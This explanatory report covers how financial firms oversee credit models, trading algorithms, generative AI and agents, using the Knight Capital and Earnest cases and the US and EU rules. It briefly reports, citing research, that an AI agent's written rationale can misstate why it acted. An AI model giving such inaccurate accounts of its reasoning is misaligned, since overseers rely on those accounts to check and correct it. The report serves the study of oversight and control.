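# Human oversight of AI in financial institutions: what boards and senior managers must understand about their tools

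## Which AI tools do financial institutions use, and who oversees them?

Financial institutions have used computers to make or inform decisions about money for decades. Banks score borrowers with statistical formulas, insurers use them to price policies, and investment firms run programs that place orders far faster than a trader could. Newer tools that use artificial intelligence (AI) also write letters, answer customers and carry out multi-step tasks. Human oversight is the work people do to keep these tools reliable. They test a tool before the firm depends on it, monitor its results, overrule it when it is wrong and withdraw it when it no longer does its job. Some of these people work with the tool all day. Others, such as board directors, share responsibility for its results but may only read a line about it in a quarterly report.

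### Four kinds of tool

The oldest kind of tool is the model. Bank regulators use the word more narrowly than most people, who now often use it to mean the software behind a chatbot. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the US Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other bank regulators, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. This definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules such as "refuse applicants under 18".

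In credit scoring, the standard example, a bank enters facts about an applicant, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, and the model estimates the chance that the applicant will fail to repay, say 4%. Developers derive the weight of each fact from the records of past borrowers, using either a classical statistical formula or machine learning. With machine learning, software searches the records for patterns itself and may combine hundreds of facts in ways that nobody can easily describe.

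A trading algorithm goes further, because it acts. If a pension fund wants to sell a million shares, one large order would push the price down, so the algorithm splits it into small orders and places them over the day. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI trading systems, identifies three assumptions behind how firms and regulators have overseen such programs. The first is that somebody has written down the program's logic, so others can inspect it. The second is that the firm's own books, which staff reconcile every day, show its current position. The third is that the version the firm tested will keep doing the same thing with the same inputs until someone deliberately changes it.

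Generative AI produces text, code or other content, usually with a large language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. In customer service, a generative AI assistant might read a complaint about a failed card payment, look up the bank's policy and draft a reply for an employee to send. Written replies are harder to check than credit scores, which a bank can eventually compare with whether borrowers repaid. If a reply misstates a fee, the error may go undetected unless the customer notices it.

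An AI agent plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using software tools, with little human direction. Given a loan file, it might read the applicant's income from the payslips, order a credit report, notice that a bank statement is missing, ask the applicant for it, run the credit-scoring model and draft a recommendation. An agent can therefore use the other AI tools as part of its work, and an early mistake, such as a misread payslip, affects every later step. techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026) lists fraud-detection agents in contact centres among the systems already in use, but techUK is a trade body for technology companies and has an interest in showing that agents are being adopted.

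Ren and colleagues show that agents also violate all three assumptions about trading algorithms. An agent's written rationale can misstate why it acted. The agent keeps its own memory, which shapes later decisions, and it does not reliably repeat a decision on identical inputs. The vendor may even update the underlying language model, so the firm is no longer running what it tested. They study trading, but there is little reason to expect a loan-processing agent built on the same language models to be more reliable.

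### The life of a credit-scoring model

The people who oversee these tools have established roles, which firms developed for models of the first kind. For example, a bank might want a new model for its personal loans.

The head of personal lending is the *business owner*, the manager who wants the tool, will use its output and answers for the lending that results. The owner starts by writing down the tool's purpose, here to estimate the chance that an applicant for an unsecured personal loan will default within a year. The exact wording matters because a hurried lender may later be tempted to use the model for small-business loans, although it was trained only on household data. The Federal Reserve warns that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk when people misapply it. *Model risk* is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. This definition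 is broader than the Federal Reserve's, which covers only adverse financial consequences, because a creditworthy family that the bank turns away is also harmed, whether or not the harm shows up in the bank's accounts.

*Developers*, usually statisticians or data scientists, then build the model. Much of this work requires judgement, such as choosing which years of lending data to use, what counts as a default, and how to account for applicants the bank refused, whose repayment nobody observed. Before handing the model over, they test it on loans kept out of its training data and on loans from a different period. A model that passes the first test but fails the second has probably learned patterns specific to the years it was trained on.

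How much scrutiny a tool then receives depends on its *materiality*, or how much it matters given its purpose and the size of the decisions that depend on it. A model that scores every applicant for a £3 billion loan book has high materiality. For a tool with low materiality, such as one that forecasts the number of customer calls on Monday, the bank may do little more than list it and monitor its performance. It makes sense for risk staff to confirm the rating, since an owner with a launch date to meet has a reason to set it low.

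*Independent risk staff*, who did not build the model and do not profit from its launch, carry out the *validation*, a check of whether the model works as intended and where its limits lie. They review the design, assumptions and choice of data, and compare the model's predictions with what borrowers actually did. If a machine-learning model is too complex to examine line by line, the Federal Reserve suggests more practical checks, such as comparing it with other models. Suppose the validators in this bank find that the records contain few self-employed borrowers and that the model underestimates how often they default.

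The effect of that finding depends on what regulators call *effective challenge*, which is criticism by people with the skill, independence and standing to bring about change. Reviewers need all three. A skilled validator whose bonus depends on the launch date is not independent, and a junior analyst may be skilled and independent but lack the standing to make anyone answer a memo. The Federal Reserve cares more about the rigour of the review than about where the reviewers sit on the organisation chart. That is sensible, although a reviewer's position often determines whether anyone listens.

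*Senior management*, the executives who run the firm and answer for particular areas, decides whether to approve a model of this importance, often through a committee. Here the committee approves the model on the condition that self-employed applicants go to a human underwriter. In urgent cases, the Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may use a model before the validators have finished, provided that the bank informs those involved of the model's limitations and adds controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

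Once the model is live, loan officers see its scores beside each application and can *override* them, replacing the model's output with their own decision. An officer might lend to a customer with a poor score because the missed payments resulted from a divorce that is now settled. The owner's team and the risk staff also measure the model's performance at regular intervals, which is called *ongoing monitoring*. They look mainly for *drift*, a change over time in the data the model receives, or in how those data relate to outcomes, that can make the model less accurate even though nobody has altered it. For example, if the bank begins to take applications through a price-comparison website, the applicants may be younger than those the model learned from. If rents rise sharply, people with the same income and debts as before may default more often.

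The developers can recalibrate a drifting model or rebuild it. Eventually the owner and the risk staff replace it. They keep the old model's documentation because the loans it scored may stay on the books for years and a customer can still dispute a refusal.

*Internal audit* and the *board* oversee the model less directly. Auditors check whether everyone else followed the bank's policy, for example whether validation came before launch and whether the self-employed applicants actually reached an underwriter. They do not rebuild or revalidate the model. Bankers speak of three lines of defence, with developers and owners in the first, independent risk staff in the second and audit in the third. The board sits above all three. Its directors set the firm's strategy and risk limits and hold its managers to account. They decide how much lending risk the bank will bear and need reports that show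 when its models are pushing risk past that limit, but they do not inspect formulas. Several of these posts carry legal duties.

The scheme is designed for models developed inside the bank, but the developer often works for a vendor, which may treat the code and training data as trade secrets. The Federal Reserve says the same principles apply to purchased models, so the bank's validators have to check them without relying on the code or training data, for instance by testing the vendor's scores against the bank's own customer records.

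### How common AI is, and how much of it acts alone

The newest official figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets. It is their fourth survey of this kind. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The share was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, but the regulators caution against comparing these figures directly because the respondents and the scope of the questions changed.

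The survey was also voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) noted while it was open, and firms with something to report were probably more likely to answer. The 86% therefore describes the regulated firms that chose to reply, not the whole industry. Definitions are also loose, which is why Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise scepticism about banks' claims of AI adoption.

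*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that firms rated only around 7% of their AI systems as highly material, down from 16% in 2024, although the absolute number rose. Generative AI makes up 56% of all systems, and about 31% of all systems serve operations and IT. Outside suppliers provide 39% of all systems but 53% of the highly material ones, which makes the vendor problem worse for the systems with the highest stakes. Ten firms account for 43% of all reported systems, while almost half of the firms have ten systems or fewer and are unlikely to keep a department of validators for them.

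How much AI tools do on their own is a separate question from how widely they are used. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each output before it takes effect, as when a loan officer signs off every decision. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes matching the arrangement to the risk and names fraud detection as a fit for a human on the loop. A card payment has to clear in seconds, and no bank could employ enough people to approve each one. A single tool can also combine the two arrangements. For example, a lender might accept the safest applicants automatically and send the doubtful ones to an officer.

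Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire in the 2026 survey, 80% have deployed AI agents and another 14% plan to do so within a year. The table breaks down agent use by level of autonomy, and its right-hand column gives the person's position at each level. Firms could report more than one level, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms | Where the person stands |
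|---|---|---|
| Support a human decision | 80% | Makes the decision |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | Sets the rules, then on the loop |
| Act alone except where an action needs approval | 22% | In the loop for those actions, on the loop for the rest |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | On the loop, at a distance |

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms, and few others seem eager to use agents for sensitive work. DIGIT reports that 16% of firms use agents for automated messages to customers, or 34% including planned deployments, but that no more than 9% use them, or plan to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary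 of a Financial Times report.

The 2% in the table is a share of firms, so it doesn't measure how often AI decides alone. A bank with millions of customers counts as much as a small broker. The table also covers only agents, which excludes a credit-scoring model that turns applicants down automatically. The previous survey, the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), came closer to measuring this because it counted uses of AI of every kind. In November 2024, Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that 55% of those uses, across 118 firms, involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of that group were semi-autonomous, where the system made a range of decisions itself and left critical or ambiguous ones to people. Fully autonomous uses made up 2% of the total, which matches the 2026 figure only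 by coincidence because it is a share of uses rather than firms.

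## Why can an AI system not be left to run unattended?

When a customer taps a card in a shop, the bank's fraud system accepts or blocks the payment within seconds, without an employee approving each decision. Employees still oversee the system. They set how suspicious a payment must look before the system blocks it, track how many honest customers it turns away, take those customers' calls, and can change the settings or switch the system off. The bank is responsible for any payments the system wrongly blocks.

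An AI system is unattended if nobody watches it, nobody can stop it in time, or nobody is responsible for what it does. An employee who watches orders on a screen but cannot halt them isn't attending to the system in any useful sense, and neither is a director who accepts responsibility for a tool that nobody monitors.

*The Mills Review*, the FCA's July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, includes a five-step scale of human involvement. At the first step, a person operates the AI, for example by asking it to summarise the terms of a loan. At the second, the person is a collaborator who plans and acts with the AI. The person then becomes a consultant who guides the AI while it leads, and at the fourth step an approver who signs off its key steps. At the last step, the person is an observer who monitors a system that acts within limits the firm has set in advance. Card-fraud systems already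 run this way. In the terms used earlier, the approver is a human in the loop and the observer is a human on the loop. An unattended system would be beyond the last step because it would have no observer.

The degree of human oversight affects when people find out about a mistake. An approver can catch a bad payment before it leaves the bank, while an observer usually sees it afterwards. When people only observe, the firm has to decide beforehand what the system may do and how quickly someone can halt it.

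### What a test before launch can miss

A bank still needs people to watch an AI tool after months of validation, because validators test one version of the tool, on past data, for one stated purpose. At least six things can go wrong afterwards: new data differ from the test data, staff use the tool for something else, a vendor changes it, it produces false answers, a fault repeats at machine speed, or its results turn out to be unfair.

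Drift is usually the slowest of these problems to show. The FCA notes that financial products, fraud patterns and consumer behaviour all change after a firm has tested a model. Fraud models are difficult to keep up to date because fraudsters respond to them. When a model blocks one method, fraudsters try another, so the model becomes outdated partly because it worked.

In lending, the damage can stay hidden for a year or more, because nobody knows a score was wrong until the borrower misses payments. The figures in this example are invented, since firms have little reason to publish their losses from a drifting model. A lender makes 20,000 personal loans a year of £8,000 each, and its model puts the average chance of default at 5%, so it expects 1,000 defaults. If rents rise and the true rate is 7%, there are 1,400 defaults, and the extra 400 put £3.2 million at risk before any recoveries.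 Each score looked normal on the day of the decision, and the software reported no error because nothing in it had broken. The lender will notice the problem only if someone compares the predictions with results as they arrive.

The opposite mistake is harder to find. If the model becomes too strict, the lender refuses people who would have repaid, and it never learns this because it has no repayment records for the applicants it refused.

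Some newer models keep learning after launch, which may help with drift. The FCA points out that these models can respond sooner to a new kind of fraud. But a system that changes after launch is also harder to test and audit, and the validators' approval applies only to the earlier version they reviewed.

Staff can also misapply a tool that hasn't changed. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes such a case at Knight Capital, an American brokerage. In October 2011, the firm used test data for a weekend drill of its disaster-recovery systems. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks continued using the test data to generate price quotes automatically, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The data were suitable for the drill, but Knight had no way to check whether its systems were relying on stale data.

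Generative AI makes this kind of misuse easier, because firms can adapt a general-purpose model to many tasks, including some its makers never had in mind. If a bank buys an assistant to summarise complaints, a busy manager may well ask it which complaints to uphold. The assistant will answer, even though nobody has tested how well it judges complaints.

A vendor can also change a tool without the firm's staff touching it. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, imagine a hedge fund that trades on news. The fund licenses a vendor's language model to turn each article into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the fund's own software turns those numbers into trades. The strategy performs well for eighteen months. Then the vendor upgrades the model, the same article produces different numbers, and the fund's pattern of gains and losses changes.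 No alarm goes off because the news feed, the vendor's model and the fund's software are each working as designed.

Any firm that buys important AI tools from outside suppliers faces the same risk as this hypothetical fund. A contract can require the vendor to announce upgrades, but this helps only if someone at the firm reads the notice and retests the tool.

Generative AI can give false answers that sound right, which the industry calls hallucinations. The best-known legal ruling on one involves Air Canada. As PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts, Jake Moffatt consulted the airline's chatbot after his grandmother died, and it told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy. It refused his claim and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia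 called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline liable. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a bank whose chatbot invents a fee waiver would struggle to use the same defence.

This sort of error is likely on financial questions because the answer often depends on an exact limit or date. In November 2025 the AI Incident Database, a public record of reported AI failures, logged a test of popular chatbots by the British consumer group Which?. The chatbots allegedly advised people to exceed the yearly limit on ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts, and misstated tax rules. When the researchers asked how to claim a tax refund, two presented links to paid refund companies alongside the free government service, according to the database. These were public chatbots, not assistants that a bank had restricted to its own policies, and newer models probably do better on the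 same questions. A bank still needs to know how well its own assistant answers questions about its own products. The FCA warns that a model can do well overall and still be unreliable on the questions where a mistake would hurt customers most.

A model may answer similar questions differently when the wording, context or settings change, even if none of its answers is outright false. This hardly matters for a first draft of a newsletter, but it matters a good deal when two customers in the same position get different answers about whether their insurance covers a flood and the insurer cannot work out why. An AI agent can also rely on a false answer in later steps, as with the misread payslip.

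### Knight Capital: a fault at machine speed

Less than a year after the drill, Knight had a far more serious failure one morning. The program responsible was ordinary trading software that followed fixed rules and used no AI. That makes the case easier to follow than most AI failures, but the same sequence of events could happen with an AI system.

Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. In July 2012 Knight added new code to SMARS so its customers could join a programme for retail investors at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers.

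Power Peg would also send orders endlessly if anyone reactivated it. A counter used to track how many shares it had traded and stop it when the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

SMARS ran on eight servers. A technician copied the new code to seven and missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. On 1 August, the first day of the programme, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg.

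At about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30 and before any damage was done, an internal system began emailing Knight's staff about the error. It sent 97 automatic emails that named SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and the people who received them generally didn't read them.

Knight had received 212 customer orders for the opening auction, and Power Peg responded by sending millions of its own. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. That is nearly 1,500 trades a second, so in the ten seconds an employee might need to ask a colleague what was going on, the system would make about 15,000 more. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others. It lost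 over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

People at Knight were watching, and senior staff saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, so users had to remember them. It also sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Meanwhile, the technicians looked for the cause with the system still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well and made the problem worse.

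The Knight case is evidence that automatic software needs oversight, and that putting a person in front of a screen is not enough. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation or a procedure for reading the emails could have prevented the event. It also faulted Knight for having no firm-wide financial limit that would automatically block further orders, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. People have to arrange these safeguards before a failure, because at 1,500 trades a second there is little they can work out during one.

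Responsibility for the controls existed mainly on paper. The chief executive had signed the annual certificate on Knight's trading controls in March 2012 without noticing that it confirmed only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. After the test-data loss the previous autumn, Knight had fixed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but had not asked whether other systems might also send mistaken orders.

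In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. The fine was small compared with the trading loss, which had already left Knight with serious capital problems.

### Earnest Operations: unfair results from a working model

In July 2025, Earnest Operations, an American student loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims about its lending, including its use of AI models (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Nothing had broken down at the company. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

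The main allegation concerns a proxy, or stand-in, for race. A lender can leave race out of its model and still treat racial groups differently, because other facts about an applicant are related to race. Statisticians and lawyers use the term *disparate impact* when a rule that looks neutral falls more heavily on one group. This can happen without the developer intending it, because a model trained to predict default accurately will tend to use a proxy that improves its predictions.

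According to *In the matter of Earnest Operations LLC*, from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate until September 2017. This US government figure is the average rate of loan defaults associated with a particular college. An applicant with a flawless payment record could therefore lose points because others from the same college had defaulted. The Attorney General alleged that the variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, in both approvals and loan terms.

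According to this account, Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. It also did not test how particular inputs affected different groups, or test the decisions of its human underwriters. A disparate-impact test starts by comparing approval rates and prices across groups. Analysts can then run the model again without a suspect input to see how far the gap narrows and how much accuracy they lose. Earnest had a rule that its compliance officer must receive written confirmation that each new lending criterion met its fair-lending policy, but the officer never received any.

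Ordinary monitoring would probably have missed this. Risk staff who check whether a model predicts defaults correctly may find that it does, and the college's default rate may even have improved the predictions. Someone has to check separately who bears the errors, and this becomes more pressing as the methods improve. In a study of US mortgages summarised by Aldridge and Krawciw, Fuster and colleagues (2022) found that replacing a traditional model with machine learning increased the disparity between racial and ethnic groups. They attributed this mainly to the new model's flexibility in finding statistical patterns, rather than to any input that resembled race.

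Earnest had people at the end of the process but did not give them enough information. When employees refused an application, they picked the reasons from a drop-down menu that left out some of the educational facts the models used. If the real reason was missing, they chose another. A later model generated the reasons, but when it failed to produce one, an employee had to explain the refusal without being able to see why the scoring model had made it. As a result, some applicants allegedly received the wrong reasons and could not have known what to correct.

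Under the settlement, Earnest has to test its lending models for fairness every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also keep an inventory of its models and set up an oversight team with a named chair. These continuing requirements are more significant than the payment, which is modest for a lender, because passing one test would not show whether lending will be fair to next year's applicants or under next year's model.

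### When several tools fail together

AI tools may fail to catch one another's mistakes when they rely on the same data. Suppose that two checks each miss one bad loan application in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one bad application in a hundred. But if both use the same wrong income figure from a payroll-data company, they will tend to fail on the same applications, and the second check adds little. The bank may also have used that figure to set credit limits and to choose whom to offer a larger loan, so the same error affects several departments that each believe they made their own decision.

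The textbook formula for diversification shows how much is lost. Take *n* AI agents whose losses all have the same variance σ² (a measure of how widely they swing), and let ρ be the correlation between the losses of any two, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they move in step. The variance of the average loss is

σ²/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρσ².

As the number of agents grows, the first part shrinks towards zero and the second approaches ρσ². If the agents' losses are unrelated, the average loss across a thousand agents varies much less than the average across ten, but if the correlation is 0.3, almost a third of the original variance remains however many agents there are.

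In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve writing in their own names, prove a similar result for the worst outcomes. If many agents run on the same foundation model (a general-purpose model that firms adapt to their own tasks), adding more agents does not dilute the risk of a fault in that model, whether the agents belong to one bank or to fifty. The numbers in the simulations are illustrative, so the paper does not estimate how likely such a failure is.

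Firms can fail together even without a common supplier. In August 2007 one or more large funds that traded shares by computer model had to sell their holdings quickly. The sales moved prices, and funds with similar portfolios lost money even though they had no formal connection with the sellers. Aldridge and Krawciw treat this "Quant Meltdown" as a forerunner of what could happen if AI trading systems learn similar strategies from the same public data. People had designed the strategies used in 2007, and each fund could have looked sensible to its own risk staff.

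The FCA sees the same two routes in retail finance. An outage, a security breach or a decline in quality at one model provider could affect every firm that relies on it. Lenders with similar models could also withdraw from the same group of customers at the same time. A family that one lender wrongly refuses can normally try another, but that is little help if the next lender's model makes the same mistake. Regulators may find it hard to anticipate these problems because they have limited information about which firms depend on which providers.

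A firm's own supervision does least to reduce the risk that firms share when they depend on the same foundation model. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove this risk and that somebody has to limit the dependence on any single model beforehand. A bank cannot see what its competitors have bought, but it can at least find out which of its own tools share a provider and keep another way of doing the essential work.

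### Would fewer people be safer?

Supervision costs money and may not improve safety. People are inconsistent, get tired and are sometimes prejudiced. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than the people who check it, their checks may do more harm than good.

Decent evidence supports this, some of it from the cases above. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could overrule its models on approvals and prices, with no written policy on when to do so. They could give an applicant with a job at a top law firm better terms than the score supported. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office found that some applicants in similar financial positions received different outcomes. At Knight, technicians made the damage worse when they tried to repair the system. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders already worry about bored staff overlooking the mistakes of models that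 are right most of the time.

Machines can also be fairer. Bartlett and colleagues (2022), as summarized by Aldridge and Krawciw, found that algorithmic mortgage lenders still charged Latino and Black borrowers higher rates than others, but the gap was smaller than at traditional lenders.

In a newer example from customer service, Singapore's Trust Bank says its generative AI chatbot halved the number of chats its staff had to handle and contributed to a fall of about 40% in complaints (Prabhudesai, 2026, *Trust Bank cuts human support chats by 50% with Gen-AI chatbot*). These are the bank's own figures, and complaints are a poor measure of wrong answers because a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain. Even so, it would make little sense to require an employee to read every reply about how to replace a lost card.

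The argument is weak because it deals only with the average. Nagaraj and Lee adapt a formula that banks use for loans, in which the expected loss is the chance of default times the share of the debt lost times the amount owed. For an AI agent, the expected harm is the probability of a harmful action times its severity times its "blast radius", or how far the damage spreads. A more accurate machine lowers the probability, but it may also increase the blast radius, because one machine now does the work of hundreds of people.

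An invented lender shows how this plays out. It decides 100,000 applications a year, and its loan officers get 10% of them wrong, which makes 10,000 errors. If the officers err independently of each other, that total barely changes from year to year. Its standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 95 errors. A model gets only 5% of the decisions wrong in a normal year, but in one year out of fifty a fault in its data makes it wrong half the time. Its long-run error rate is

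0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 50% = 5.9%.

The model is much better than the officers on average. In the bad year it makes 50,000 errors.

Now suppose that risk staff notice the fault after two weeks and repair it. The model gets about 1,900 decisions wrong during those two weeks and about 4,800 during the rest of the year, or 6,700 in all. The lender would be foolish to go back to its loan officers or to dismiss the few people who watch the model.

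The example is a little too favourable to the officers, who in reality may all follow the same bad manual or share the same prejudice. Their errors then add up too. Human judgement can also lead to large losses. One of Aldridge and Krawciw's case studies is a $45 billion fund, run on human judgement, that collapsed when it was forced to cut its positions. They argue that an AI-run strategy can be safer, but only if the firm builds the necessary controls.

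Whether supervision is worth its cost depends on the harm an error does. In the example, supervision avoids about 43,000 errors once in fifty years, or some 870 a year on average. If the tool forecasts how many customers will call on Monday, an error means a few idle or overworked staff, and close supervision probably isn't worth its cost. But wrongly refusing mortgages to some 870 families a year is a lot of harm. Some losses also shouldn't be averaged over fifty years, because they are so large that the firm may not survive them.

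The objection is right about one common form of supervision, having a person approve every output. For routine work that the firm can easily undo, this is slow and expensive, and the person may add more errors than they remove. The FCA expects firms to automate such tasks further and to keep stronger controls for actions that are high-value or important to a customer. A chatbot that explains how to delete a payee needs someone to read a sample of its answers and look into complaints. If it starts telling customers whether they qualify for hardship relief, the bank should reconsider how much checking the chatbot needs.

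A bank also cannot assume that it will always have people who can do this checking. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI* describes how the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut customer-support jobs for AI and later reversed the cuts. One employee it had made redundant, who had worked there for 25 years and had helped test the chatbot's responses, chose not to return.

The objection is weakest when an action is fast and the firm cannot undo it. Nagaraj and Lee prove that no amount of detection afterwards can substitute for preventing such an action. Their result follows almost directly from their assumption that a reviewer cannot intercept the action, but that assumption fairly describes Knight's 4 million completed trades. The $2 million limit on Knight's account was already there on the morning of 1 August, and connecting it to the orders would have cost far less than $460 million.

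## What do financial regulators require?

Knight's chief executive signed a certificate on the firm's trading controls because a federal rule required one every year. Few rules are that specific, and most financial regulators have written no separate law for AI. They apply existing duties on lending, trading and the treatment of customers, and publish guidance on how those duties work when software makes the decision.

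A regulator can fine a firm that breaks a statute or regulation, and can sometimes fine its managers too. Guidance has no such force, but a supervisor may consult it when judging whether a bank is well run, so a bank that ignores it can expect the supervisor to ask why.

### Trading: limits, alerts and a way to stop

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, applied to Knight. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. It covers brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or let customers trade through their connection. These brokers must have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that look like mistakes, before they reach the market. Each year the broker must review these controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule and that the review took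 place.

The certificate identifies a person responsible for the controls but does not ensure that the controls work. Knight had been subject to the rule for about a year when Power Peg began trading.

The European Union's rule for trading firms, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, is more specific about operations. Since 3 January 2018, it has applied to investment firms that trade by algorithm. While a firm is sending orders, it must monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorder. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent control team, such as risk management, must do this. The firm's systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event, which at Knight's pace would still have allowed about 7,500 unwanted trades.

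The same regulation requires a *kill function* that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all connected trading venues. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order, so it can stop a faulty program without stopping everything else. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does. Each year the risk staff write a validation report on the firm's algorithmic trading, which senior management must approve.

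A kill function cancels only unfilled orders. It would not have undone Knight's completed trades, so the regulation also requires limits on the price, size and number of orders that apply before an order leaves the firm.

Both rules apply whether or not the software uses AI. The American rule covers every order a broker sends, and the European rule covers any program that decides the details of an order with little or no human intervention. An AI agent that placed orders would therefore already fall under both.

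### American banks: SR 11-7 and its replacement

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. American banks managed their models under this guidance, known as SR 11-7, for fifteen years. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, whose definition of a model appears above. The new guidance keeps the main ideas, including materiality, validation and effective challenge, but is shorter and less demanding.

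| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it is meant for | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Board and senior management | A passage setting out their duties | Not mentioned in the governance chapter |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as the model's purpose and changes warrant |
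| List of models in use | Banks should keep one | Described as common practice |
| Departing from the guidance | Banks should confirm that they conform | Brings no supervisory criticism by itself |

Under the 2011 passage on directors and executives, the board was ultimately responsible for model risk but would normally delegate the work to senior management. Senior managers were to set policies, assign competent staff, evaluate model results, make sure effective challenge took place, read the findings of validators and auditors, and fix problems promptly. They were also to report regularly to the board on significant model risk, both from individual models and from all models combined. Directors were to check that this risk stayed within their tolerance and order changes if it did not. The board or its delegates were to approve the bank's model policies and review them every year.

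The governance chapter of the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 recommends clear roles and named individuals for key activities, but it mentions neither the board nor senior management. American directors are still responsible for their bank's risks under banking and company law, but they no longer have the clearest official description of what that responsibility involves when the risk comes from a model. A busy board may well take this omission as permission to spend less time on model risk.

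The sentence about supervisory criticism changed the law less than it seems to. The agencies had already adopted rules in 2021 that stop examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. SR 26-2 cites those rules in a footnote, which still allows for action over violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its main credit model can therefore still object, but has to show that the omission was unsafe or unlawful, which is harder than showing that the bank departed from guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

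The exclusion of generative AI and agents matters more in practice. SR 26-2 covers a bank's credit-scoring formula but not a loan-processing agent that runs the formula, although the agent can do at least as much damage. The agencies excluded these tools as "novel and rapidly evolving", and they leave each bank to choose controls through its ordinary risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must work out many of the hard questions about agents themselves. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that fast progress makes definitive guidance impractical, but argues that banks must still confront the risks.

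Other law supports Stanley's point. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them, whatever software it used. The wrong reasons that Earnest's staff allegedly picked from a menu would be just as problematic if a language model had written them. Privacy and data-security rules also still apply. *Bank AI Audits* (2026), from the trade blog Regulatory Council, describes a likely failure in which a bank marks a tool as outside model risk management and no other department takes it on, leaving it with no owner, no file on its vendor and no record of who approved it.

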